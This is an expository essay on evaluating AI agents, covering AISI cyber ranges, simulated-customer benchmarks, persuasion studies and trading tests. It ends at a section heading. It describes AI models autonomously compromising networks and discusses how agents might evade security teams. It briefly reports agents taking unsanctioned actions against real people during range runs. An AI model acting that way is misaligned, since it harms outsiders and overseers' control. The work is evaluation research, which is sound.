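Earlier tests of hacking skill mostly used capture-the-flag challenges, where an agent has to find a piece of text hidden on a vulnerable server. These are easy to score, but each one tests a skill in isolation, while a real attack combines dozens of steps across many machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a range meant to test the whole sequence. It simulates a corporate network that can be completely taken over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out getting in. Scorers group the steps into nine milestones to measure partial progress, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), and a run can use up to 100 million tokens (word fragments a model reads and writes).

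In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

The newer version was also the first to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed on this range, but AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT.

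### What the missing defenders change

AISI says that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, and it made no stronger claim after the May results.

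This caution is right because a security team's reaction is a responsive factor, meaning that it depends on what the agent does. A team has nothing to react to if the agent makes no attempt, and more to react to if the agent sets off 50 alerts than if it sets off two. The range has no security team, so the reaction is absent in every attempt. The score is therefore a frozen-response result, like the success rate of bulk mail with the spam filter switched off.

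An evaluator can't reliably estimate how often an agent would succeed against a security team by multiplying its success rate on an undefended range by the share of attempts the team would have missed, because the attempts that get furthest can also give the team the most to notice. Suppose an agent finishes 6 of 10 attempts, as the newer Mythos Preview did, and the evaluator then shows recordings of all ten to a security team. The team says it would have stopped four of the six successful attempts and one of the four failures (the team's numbers are invented). Multiplying the 60% success rate by the 50% of attempts that escaped notice gives 30%, but only two of the ten attempts, or 20%, both finished and escaped notice.

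Even the 20% is an estimate for an agent that behaves as if nobody is watching. An agent that knew about the team might act more cautiously and do better, or it might spend so much effort hiding that it ran out of tokens. The recordings can't be used to tell which is more likely, because being noticed had no consequences in any of the recorded attempts. They are still useful to defenders. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, points out that security teams can learn from a range's logs what an agent's activity looks like on a network.

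### Networks that nobody is watching

Some organisations have nobody monitoring their networks. For an attack on one of these, the absence of a defender is insulated, so a simulated network without defenders is the right test in this respect.

Such targets may be common enough to matter a great deal. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said of a later AISI test in December 2026 that it was possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). He also noted that the simulated network in that test might be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

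A firm without a defender will still lack one during a single attack, but a year of attacks on thousands of firms would probably change how many have defenders, because companies hire security staff after a break-in or after hearing about someone else's. Test results can also lead companies to strengthen their defences. Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to monitor their systems continuously. If enough of them follow this advice, fewer networks will resemble the undefended range.

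The undefended score can also be one component of a larger estimate, though it applies only to firms whose networks no one is watching. Suppose an attacker can get initial access to 20% of firms, whether or not their networks are watched. At an unwatched firm, the agent from the example above would finish 60% of the time after getting in, so its overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. At a firm with the security team from the example, it would finish 20% of the time, so the chance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If half of all firms have such a team and the rest are unwatched, the chance for a firm picked at random is 0.08.

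An attacker would face other obstacles too. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's list, which includes the safeguards and monitoring that developers place on their models, the need to gain initial access, and any security team that is watching and responding. AISI usually switches off the developers' safeguards for its tests, so a range score leaves out this obstacle as well.

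### Zero Energy, a range with automatic defences

AISI had wanted defences in its ranges since at least February 2025, when Ghanem described plans for ranges with realistic defensive tooling. He said that capture-the-flag challenges rarely include good monitoring, and that an agent's ability to avoid getting caught was probably the first thing he would want to check. Fourteen months later, The Last Ones still had no defensive tooling. Realistic ranges are scarce, Ghanem said, partly because the people with the skills to build them are busy defending real networks. Most existing ranges were built to train people, and they often tested a single weakness with few distractions.

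On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from a harder range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no planted route for the agent to find. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review the design. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI had expected no public model to solve it in 2026.

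The range has endpoint protection, software that watches each computer for suspicious activity. But Help Net Security reports that it has no security operations centre, the team that would normally investigate alerts, and that neither people nor AI respond to incidents. As in the price-collecting example, AISI fixed a response rule for the software, but it kept human defenders absent throughout. As with the spam filter, fixing the rule is reasonable for a single run, but over months the software's maker would study successful attacks and update the rule.

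It's hard to say how much difference the endpoint protection made, because Zero Energy also differs from The Last Ones in its layout, its security controls and the absence of a planted route, and the headline results for the two ranges come from different models. AISI could isolate the effect of the protection by running the same model on Zero Energy with the software on and then off, keeping everything else the same.

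Other conditions favoured the models. A setup error let them start further inside the network than AISI had intended, although without login credentials. One built-in Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the security updates from September 2026 onwards. Mathur reports that AISI will correct the starting position and, in future, test starts from both outside and inside the network. This is a sensible change because real attackers have to get in first, which a test that starts inside doesn't measure. AISI would then have a figure for each starting position.

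### How long an agent stays in the network

Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. This difference could matter a lot with a security team present. If the team had a 5% chance each hour of noticing the agent and stopping it, the agent's chance of lasting t hours would be 0.95^t.

| Model | Solved with nobody watching | Median run | Chance of lasting that long with the invented team |
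|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | 45% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | 11% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and a run of that length would go unnoticed by the team 76% of the time. These percentages are only an illustration. A real team's chance of noticing depends on what the agent does in each hour as well as how long it runs, and the run time depends partly on how fast the provider's computers run the model. Still, two agents that tie on an undefended range could differ by a factor of four on a defended one.

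According to Diario TI, Haigh thinks attacks like these would be detectable, but that detection helps only if the defenders react in time. A team that reads its alerts once a day might miss most of a 15-hour attack but catch a 43-hour one in time to respond. A range that recorded alerts without anyone acting on them would therefore show whether the agent was noticeable, but not whether a team would have stopped it.

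Some evidence suggests that attacking a network and avoiding notice are separate skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short challenges that each test one kind of task. The newer model's average success rate was 100% in network attack simulation, up from 94%, but only 52% in the category Irregular calls "evasion", up from 51%. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero and GPT-6 Astra got full marks. If the evasion challenges are a fair guide to how well a model avoids real security teams, that jump overstates how much more dangerous the newer model is to a well-monitored company. That assumption is very uncertain, since short challenges can miss how an agent behaves over 40 hours.

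Irregular also found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, but the model solved Zero Energy, which AISI describes as a hardened network. The two results needn't conflict, because networks can be hardened to different degrees and in different ways. But "hardened", like "normal conditions", is too vague to show what a test held fixed.

### Reasons to leave defenders out

One argument for testing without defenders is that it makes scores easier to compare. A human team gets tired, changes shifts and learns from each attack, so the tenth agent would face a different defense from the first. Without defenders, every agent faces the same network. AISI uses its ranges to compare models in this way. It found that an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) did about as well on the ranges as Claude Opus 4.5, and it used this and other tests to estimate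 that open models are four to seven months behind the frontier.

On its set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, even though this understates what they can do. Similar reasoning could justify leaving out the security team, although that makes the scores too high for defended networks. But removing the defenders helps slow or noisy agents more than others, so open models might lag by more or less on defended ranges than they do on undefended ones.

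The other argument is that if a test is meant to warn governments and companies, overstating a danger may do less harm than missing it. An evaluator can also sometimes rule out success against a defended network by testing an undefended version of it. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't solve Zero Energy with nobody responding, so it would have been very unlikely to solve it against a capable security team.

This inference is safe only for the same network and the same kind of attempt. Zero Energy has no real users, cloud services or forgotten old systems like those that build up in a real company, so a model that fails there might still get into a messier network. According to Help Net Security, AISI also said that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

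These possible improvements explain why AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", in a passage quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The description is reasonable for Zero Energy, where more effort could only raise the models' scores or leave them at 100%. But the findings don't establish a floor for networks with security teams. Haigh said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable team, so the success rate on such networks could be well below 100%.

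Undefended ranges are also becoming less useful for telling the best models apart. In April 2026, AISI predicted that environments without defences would soon be too easy to separate the most capable models or show trends. Automatic defences have postponed the problem only briefly, if at all, because two models solved Zero Energy every time within weeks of each other's release or sooner. Later models can improve on a perfect score only in time and cost.

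According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents with internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 range runs in July 2026. A simulated network should at least keep an agent's actions away from outsiders, and in these runs it did not. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off.

### Putting defenders in

AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents. The simplest version would end a run at the first alert. This would probably be harsher than a real team, which has to pick out the important alerts and may take hours to act. In the current ranges, alerts never end a run. If an agent succeeded 60% of the time when alerts had no effect and 15% of the time when the first alert ended the run, its success rate against a team that relied on those alerts would probably be somewhere in between. The evaluator would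 have to tell the agent which rule applied, or the agent would have no reason to behave differently in the two tests.

A human team would be more realistic, but keeping one on duty for dozens of runs of 15 hours or more would be expensive. AISI would also have to decide whether the team may learn between runs. If it may, the results depend on the order in which the agents attack, so AISI would need to randomize the order or use a fresh team each time. An AI defender would be cheaper, and AISI could restore it to the same state before each run, as *WebArena* does with its websites. But as with any fixed opponent, an agent could score well by exploiting the defender's blind spots, even if a person checking the logs might quickly catch it.

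## Service agents tested on simulated customers

A customer-service agent has nothing to do until someone asks for help, so testing one requires a customer, whereas a cyber range works without a defender. Paying people to play customers is slow. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a second language model as the customer, and this has become the usual method.

### How the test works

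In one of the retail tasks, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. A run has five steps.

1. The evaluator loads a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, which is the same at the start of every run.
2. The agent receives a written policy, with rules on matters such as what it may cancel, and tools for reading and changing the database.
3. A language model receives instructions to play Daiki Johnson. It sees these instructions and the conversation so far, but not the policy or the database.
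4. The two exchange messages, and the agent uses its tools in between.
5. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. If the customer also needed some information, the program looks for it in the agent's messages. The run scores 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

A shop also cares whether the agent succeeds every time. Yao and colleagues therefore report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. If it succeeded in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

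C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 54% and a pass^4 of only 21%.

In the original test, only the agent can change anything. That suits refunds better than technical support, where the customer does part of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers have faulty phones. The simulated customer has 30 tools for operating a simulated phone, such as one that toggles airplane mode, and the agent has 13 for the company's records. A run succeeds if the phone works at the end.

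With GPT-4.1 as the agent, pass^1 was 74% in retail, 56% for an airline and 34% in telecom. Barres and colleagues also ran a version of the telecom test without a customer, in which the agent read a description of the fault and operated the phone itself. GPT-4.1 did 18 percentage points better in this version, and OpenAI's o4-mini 25 points better. The version without a customer measures a real skill, but it overstates how often the agent can fix a phone that the customer has to operate.

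Scores have risen a lot since then. In spring 2026, Sierra, the company where Yao and Barres developed the tests, reported that the best text models scored about 85% on a single attempt. The best voice agent reached 67% in April 2026, up from 30% the previous August. A newer banking test, in which the agent has to search a company's internal documents, is harder, and according to Barres (2026) the best score on it rose from 25.5% in March to 37.4% in May. Newer models may do better on all three.

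Old and new scores aren't strictly comparable, because many of the original tasks had faults. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from the Princeton team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, counts 24 faulty tasks out of 50. According to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some answer keys required flight cancellations that the policy forbade. Sierra has since corrected tasks in the older domains.

### A rule instead of a script

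Freezing the customer's actions would mean sending scripted messages in order, whatever the agent said. A simulated customer answers the agent's questions and can object to a wrong refund. The simulating model and its prompt set a fixed rule for how it responds, so the results hold for real customers only if they would respond similarly.

Using the same rule for every agent looks fair, but it can still rank them wrongly. Suppose one agent is good with customers who give all the details at once and bad with those who don't, and another is about equally good with both (the numbers are invented):

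| | Details all at once | Details bit by bit | Simulator: 90% all at once | Real customers: 40% all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent X** | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| **Agent Y** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

X does better in the simulation, but the shop would do better with Y. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal this, because pass^k measures how consistently an agent handles the same simulated customer, and real customers differ from one another.

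The model simulating the customer sometimes doesn't follow its instructions, for example by producing a request that contradicts the customer's goal. Barres and colleagues had two people check each of 200 conversations and found that the simulated customer made errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail conversations and 16% of telecom conversations. The errors made the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively. They attribute the lower rate in telecom to the simulated phone. When the agent asks what the status bar shows, the phone's software determines the answer, so the model has less to make up.

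### Comparisons with real people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States, and then 31 language models, play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. With four models trained to imitate users or human conversation, it succeeded less often than with people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models followed the task instructions poorly.

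The air purifier task shows how simulated customers made the agent's task easier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing Daiki Johnson typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in polite full sentences and took three. Across all the tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Words like "please" and "thanks" appeared in 49% of GPT-4o's messages and 15% of people's. People were also more likely to complain when something went wrong.

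The true gap could be even wider. The people were paid to play a part, and Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen out those who played it badly, whereas a shop can't screen its customers.

Yet some simulators predicted success rates almost as well as another group of people would have. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty, measured the gap in success rates at each level and averaged the gaps. This calibration error was 8.1 points between separate groups of people, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 17.2 for GPT-5.1. GPT-4o came close even though it wrote nothing like a customer, which is reassuring about this one agent. But a different agent might cope much worse with three-word messages, and tests with the simulator would give little warning of that. The people in the study talked to only one agent, so the study can't show whether simulators rank agents correctly.

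The people also often disagreed with the results from the program that scores the runs. They judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations the program had marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as passed. The faulty tasks probably explain some of this. But customers aren't perfect judges either, since someone who gets a refund that the policy forbids may be satisfied.

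### Which customers the simulator resembles

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared groups of users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Eight groups had about 40 people each, and a ninth had 22. They gave each person four of 18 retail tasks to attempt with a GPT-4o agent. The American groups were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

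| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error of the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

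The gap between the two dialects remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. The oldest AAVE group had 22 people, so its figure is the least certain. Still, a single simulated customer gives one success rate for all these people, so a shop whose customers mostly speak AAVE could get worse results than the simulator predicts.

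The model that simulates the customer also affects the agent's score. Across all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o as the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two developers who used different customer models could easily report a gap of that size as a difference between their agents.

The agent didn't always do better in simulation. With Americans, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. The first result may be partly an artefact of how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks, since an agent with a 30.8% chance of success would still fail five times in a row 16% of the time. Chance in the selection is less likely to explain the second result. The agent averaged 67.8% over all the retail tasks, so chance should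 have pushed its success rate on the selected tasks above 60%.

Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than conversations with simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40% of the failures with simulated users. A developer who studied only simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and might not notice that it handles confused customers badly.

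One remedy is to tell the simulating model to behave more like a person. Seshadri and colleagues found that asking it to be less polite reduced the gap for some groups. In a small experiment with 50 tasks and one prompt, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as they had hoped, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, about twice the human rate, and its calibration error rose from 18 points to 29. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) fills a gap in the earlier benchmarks by building emotional behaviour into the simulated users, but researchers would still have to compare these users with angry or anxious people to know whether the simulation had become more accurate.

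### Persuasion tested on people

For some goals, success depends entirely on how the person responds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could change people's minds in conversation, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. A program randomly assigned each arriving participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader who was online at the time, or a control conversation with an AI about a neutral topic. The control shows what people would think or do if nobody tried to persuade them.

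In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. They weren't told whether their partner was human. AI moved them further than every group of human persuaders did:

| Human persuaders | Number | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 8.2 points |
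| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 points |

After coaching with the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. But when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages about as long and as slow as the debaters' own, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI's usual replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly. Its advantage therefore depends on a background condition, a text channel that lets it send far more than a person could type in the same time.

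The fourth experiment measured donations. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's estimated effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is well established. Simulated donors would have provided much weaker evidence, since they have no money to lose by giving.

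The experiment measured real people's responses to the persuaders, but it left out how others would respond. Each participant heard from one persuader at a time, while in an election or a fundraising drive, a rival could answer the AI's claims the next day. The canvassers were also texting with strangers, and they might do better in person.

### Customers who learn

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, most of the effect had faded. Among those who answered the policy questions, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. An evaluator who looked only at the first day would greatly overestimate what one conversation achieves over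 a year.

The follow-up measured how long the effects of a single conversation last, but not what people learn from dealing with the same agent repeatedly. τ-bench doesn't measure that either, because every simulated customer starts with no memory of earlier runs. Using real people isn't enough to fix this, since most of Zhou and colleagues' participants had only one conversation with the agent.

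Suppose an airline's agent waives a £20 change fee for anyone who complains twice, and the airline wants waived fees to average less than £5 per change. In a test, 5% of customers complain twice, which costs the airline an average of £1 per change. Then the trick spreads on travel forums, and six months later 60% of customers complain twice, which raises the average to £12. The agent could meet the airline's goal at first but no longer can, although the agent itself hasn't changed. The customers' response rule depended on the agent's policy, as did that of the rival shop that learned to block the price-collecting agent.

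Customers' learning can also help an agent. Regular customers may find out which details it needs and give them straight away. Others may learn to demand a human at once, which gives the agent no chance to help them. An evaluator could give simulated customers a memory, but would also have to decide how fast they learn and whom they tell, and neither comparison with real people offers data on that. A long trial with real customers would supply some, if customers in the trial can't easily swap tips with customers outside it.

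### What simulation saves

Simulated customers cost far less than human participants, and they are the only option a developer can afford when testing a new version every day. Barres and colleagues paid about 6 cents per task for the simulated customer and 9 cents for the agent when both were GPT-4.1, or about $40 to run every task once. Seshadri and colleagues' human participants needed about ten minutes per task. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, that is £2 per conversation, or more than £550 to run all of Barres and colleagues' tasks once, before recruitment costs.

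Simulation also lets evaluators publish conversations in full for outsiders to check, without exposing anyone's personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example conversations and withheld the rest, because many contain personal data and because someone could use conversations labelled with their effects to train a more persuasive model. Outsiders can reanalyse the measurements but can't read most of what the AI told people.

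Evaluators can repeat a test with a simulated customer only while the model that plays the customer is available. Companies sometimes withdraw models, as Anthropic did in October 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model and keeping a copy.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents on simulated customers, then testing them with people on a smaller set of tasks, covering every domain and both easy and hard tasks, to see whether the ranking holds. This check has to be fairly large. If two agents each succeed about 65% of the time, 100 human conversations per agent would measure the difference between them to within about 13 percentage points either way, which is too imprecise to separate most close competitors. Narrowing that to 5 points would take about 700 conversations per agent,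 or £1,400 each at the rate above. A company could reasonably pay that to choose between two finalists, but it would still be relying on simulated customers to select the finalists.

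## Forecasting and trading

Forecasting is easier to test than customer service because a forecast usually doesn't affect the event it predicts. An agent that gives a 70% chance of rain in Lagos on Sunday doesn't change whether it rains, so an evaluator can wait for the outcome and score every agent against it. Trading agents also have to predict, but they act on their predictions by placing orders, which move prices.

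### How forecasting tests work

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has AI systems estimate the probabilities of events whose outcomes aren't known yet. Epoch AI notes that a model therefore can't have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices. Others come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability.

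In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time.

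The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the questions the newer systems answered. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline. The institute acknowledges that its estimate gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

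Direct competition also provides some evidence. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. A few weeks earlier, in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies had cautioned that such tournaments were more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests.

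For trading, the market price is a more important benchmark than the superforecasters' accuracy. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price along with each market question. In a forum post, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had done worse than that price, and that none had reliably beaten it after allowing for the number of tests. A forecaster can therefore match the superforecasters and still be unable to trade profitably, since a trader profits only where the price is wrong.

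### Forecasts that change the event

A published forecast can affect the event it predicts. Suppose a widely read agent publishes the chance that a bank will suffer a run this month. If it publishes 0%, the chance of a run is 20%, and each percentage point added to the forecast frightens enough depositors to raise that chance by 0.6 percentage points. A forecast of p therefore leads to a run with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The forecast is accurate only if p = 0.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5, or 50%.

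However, the accurate forecast wouldn't get the best score. Evaluators often score forecasts by squared error, where 0 is perfect. A forecast of 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. A forecast of 100% leads to a run 80% of the time and gets 0.20 on average, so the agent looks like a better forecaster because it helped to cause the run. (A forecast of 0% would also get 0.20, and the bank would presumably prefer it.)

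An evaluator can avoid this by keeping the forecasts sealed until the outcome is known. If the agent's job is to publish forecasts, she also needs a rule for how its readers respond. AI forecasts don't seem to change much yet. Toby Shevlane, cofounder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that they are probably having "a small impact" on markets, because some of his customers use them when trading.

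Forecasting the effects of an action is harder than ordinary forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If voters tend to turn to one party when the economy is already weak, crashes could be more common after that party wins even if its victories don't cause them. This is the difference between observing a variable's value and setting it. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. A trading agent faces a causal question every time it places an order, because it has to predict where the price will go if it buys.

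### Past prices, live prices and real money

The cheapest way to test a trading agent is a backtest. The evaluator replays a past period one step at a time, shows the agent the prices and news up to that point, and fills its orders at or near the recorded prices. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) did this with four past prediction markets. An agent using GPT-4.1 nano, a small older model, lost 2.77%, while a simple rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average gained 1.67%.

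A backtest uses recorded prices, which stay the same whatever the agent orders. It therefore assumes that the agent's orders would not have moved the prices, though they could have if placed at the time.

Backtests can also reward a model for remembering past prices. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* points out that if an evaluator in 2026 replays the market of March 2020, the model already knows how prices moved. It can therefore succeed without the skill the test is meant to measure. Correcting for the number of strategies tried doesn't solve this. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), the researchers planted a strategy that could see future prices, and it passed their correction. None of the strategies that language models had found passed, including some that had made money on new data.

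Many published backtests also leave out trading costs. In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models. Of the 75 that included a trading test, 51% deducted no costs and only 9% estimated costs from data. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) cites a reproduction of one well-known agent in which deducting costs lowered the Sharpe ratio (the return above a safe investment, divided by the volatility of returns) from 0.43 to 0.22.

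Simulated trading on live prices removes the memory problem, because nobody knows tomorrow's prices. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 models simulated portfolios for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. The models divided their money among 15 large US stocks and cash, and separately among bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. The paper assumes that the agents' trades would have "negligible influence" on prices because the assets are heavily traded. This is reasonable for one small account buying Nvidia shares, but less obviously so for a bet on whether a particular cryptocurrency will lose its peg to the dollar.

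When agents trade with real money, their trades can move prices. In the first season of its Alpha Arena contest, the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures with leverage. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, every model received the same prompt and made a decision every two to three minutes. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances ranging from $12,231 for Qwen3 Max to $4,126 for GPT-5. The six models' combined balance fell from $60,000 to about $42,300.

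In a second contest, eight models traded US technology stocks in four competitions. Only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 produced four of those six by making money in every competition, according to a post by Nof1's founder reproduced in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025).

The largest record of agents trading real money comes from a company that let users fund and configure their own agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies that began as jokes or fads) in early 2026. All the accounts ran the same Qwen model.

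| Test | Money | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveTradeBench, stocks | Simulated | 50 trading days | All 21 models gained, by 1.8% to 6.3% |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | Simulated | 50 trading days | 4 of 21 gained; range −57.6% to +20.5% |
| Alpha Arena, first season | $10,000 per model | Just over two weeks | 2 of 6 gained; range −59% to +22% |
| Alpha Arena, second contest | $10,000 per model per competition | Two weeks | 6 of 32 results in profit; about a third of the money lost |
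| Memecoin accounts | Users' own | 21 days | 16.2% of accounts in profit |

### How little a few weeks can show

None of these tests lasted long enough to separate skill from luck with much confidence. GPT-4.1 had the best stock return in LiveTradeBench, 6.25%, with an annual volatility of 10.5%. Over 50 trading days, the return of a portfolio that volatile typically differs from its expected value by nearly five percentage points. All 21 models made money, which suggests that much of the gain came from a rising market.

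The same model can also do well or badly by chance. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, backtested agents in a rally, a bear market and a crash. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. That gap is larger than the 4.5 points between the best and worst models in LiveTradeBench's stock test, although the two tests covered different periods and markets. Backtests can average out this variation by rerunning the same days, which live contests can't do.

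A live test may have to run for months to distinguish an agent's skill from luck. Suppose an agent's trades have an expected gain of 0.3% and a standard deviation of 2%. The average over n trades has a standard error of 2%/√n, so the expected gain reaches twice the standard error only after about 178 independent trades, or roughly eight and a half months at one trade per trading day. Placing more trades in the same fortnight shortens the test less than their number suggests, because trades made at the same time tend to win or lose together.

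The real-money contests are better evidence of the agents' habits than of which model trades best. In one competition, Grok 4.20 placed 158 trades and Qwen placed 1,418 under the same instructions. Nof1 warns that its first season was too short and its samples too small to identify the best trading model.

### The square-root rule of price impact

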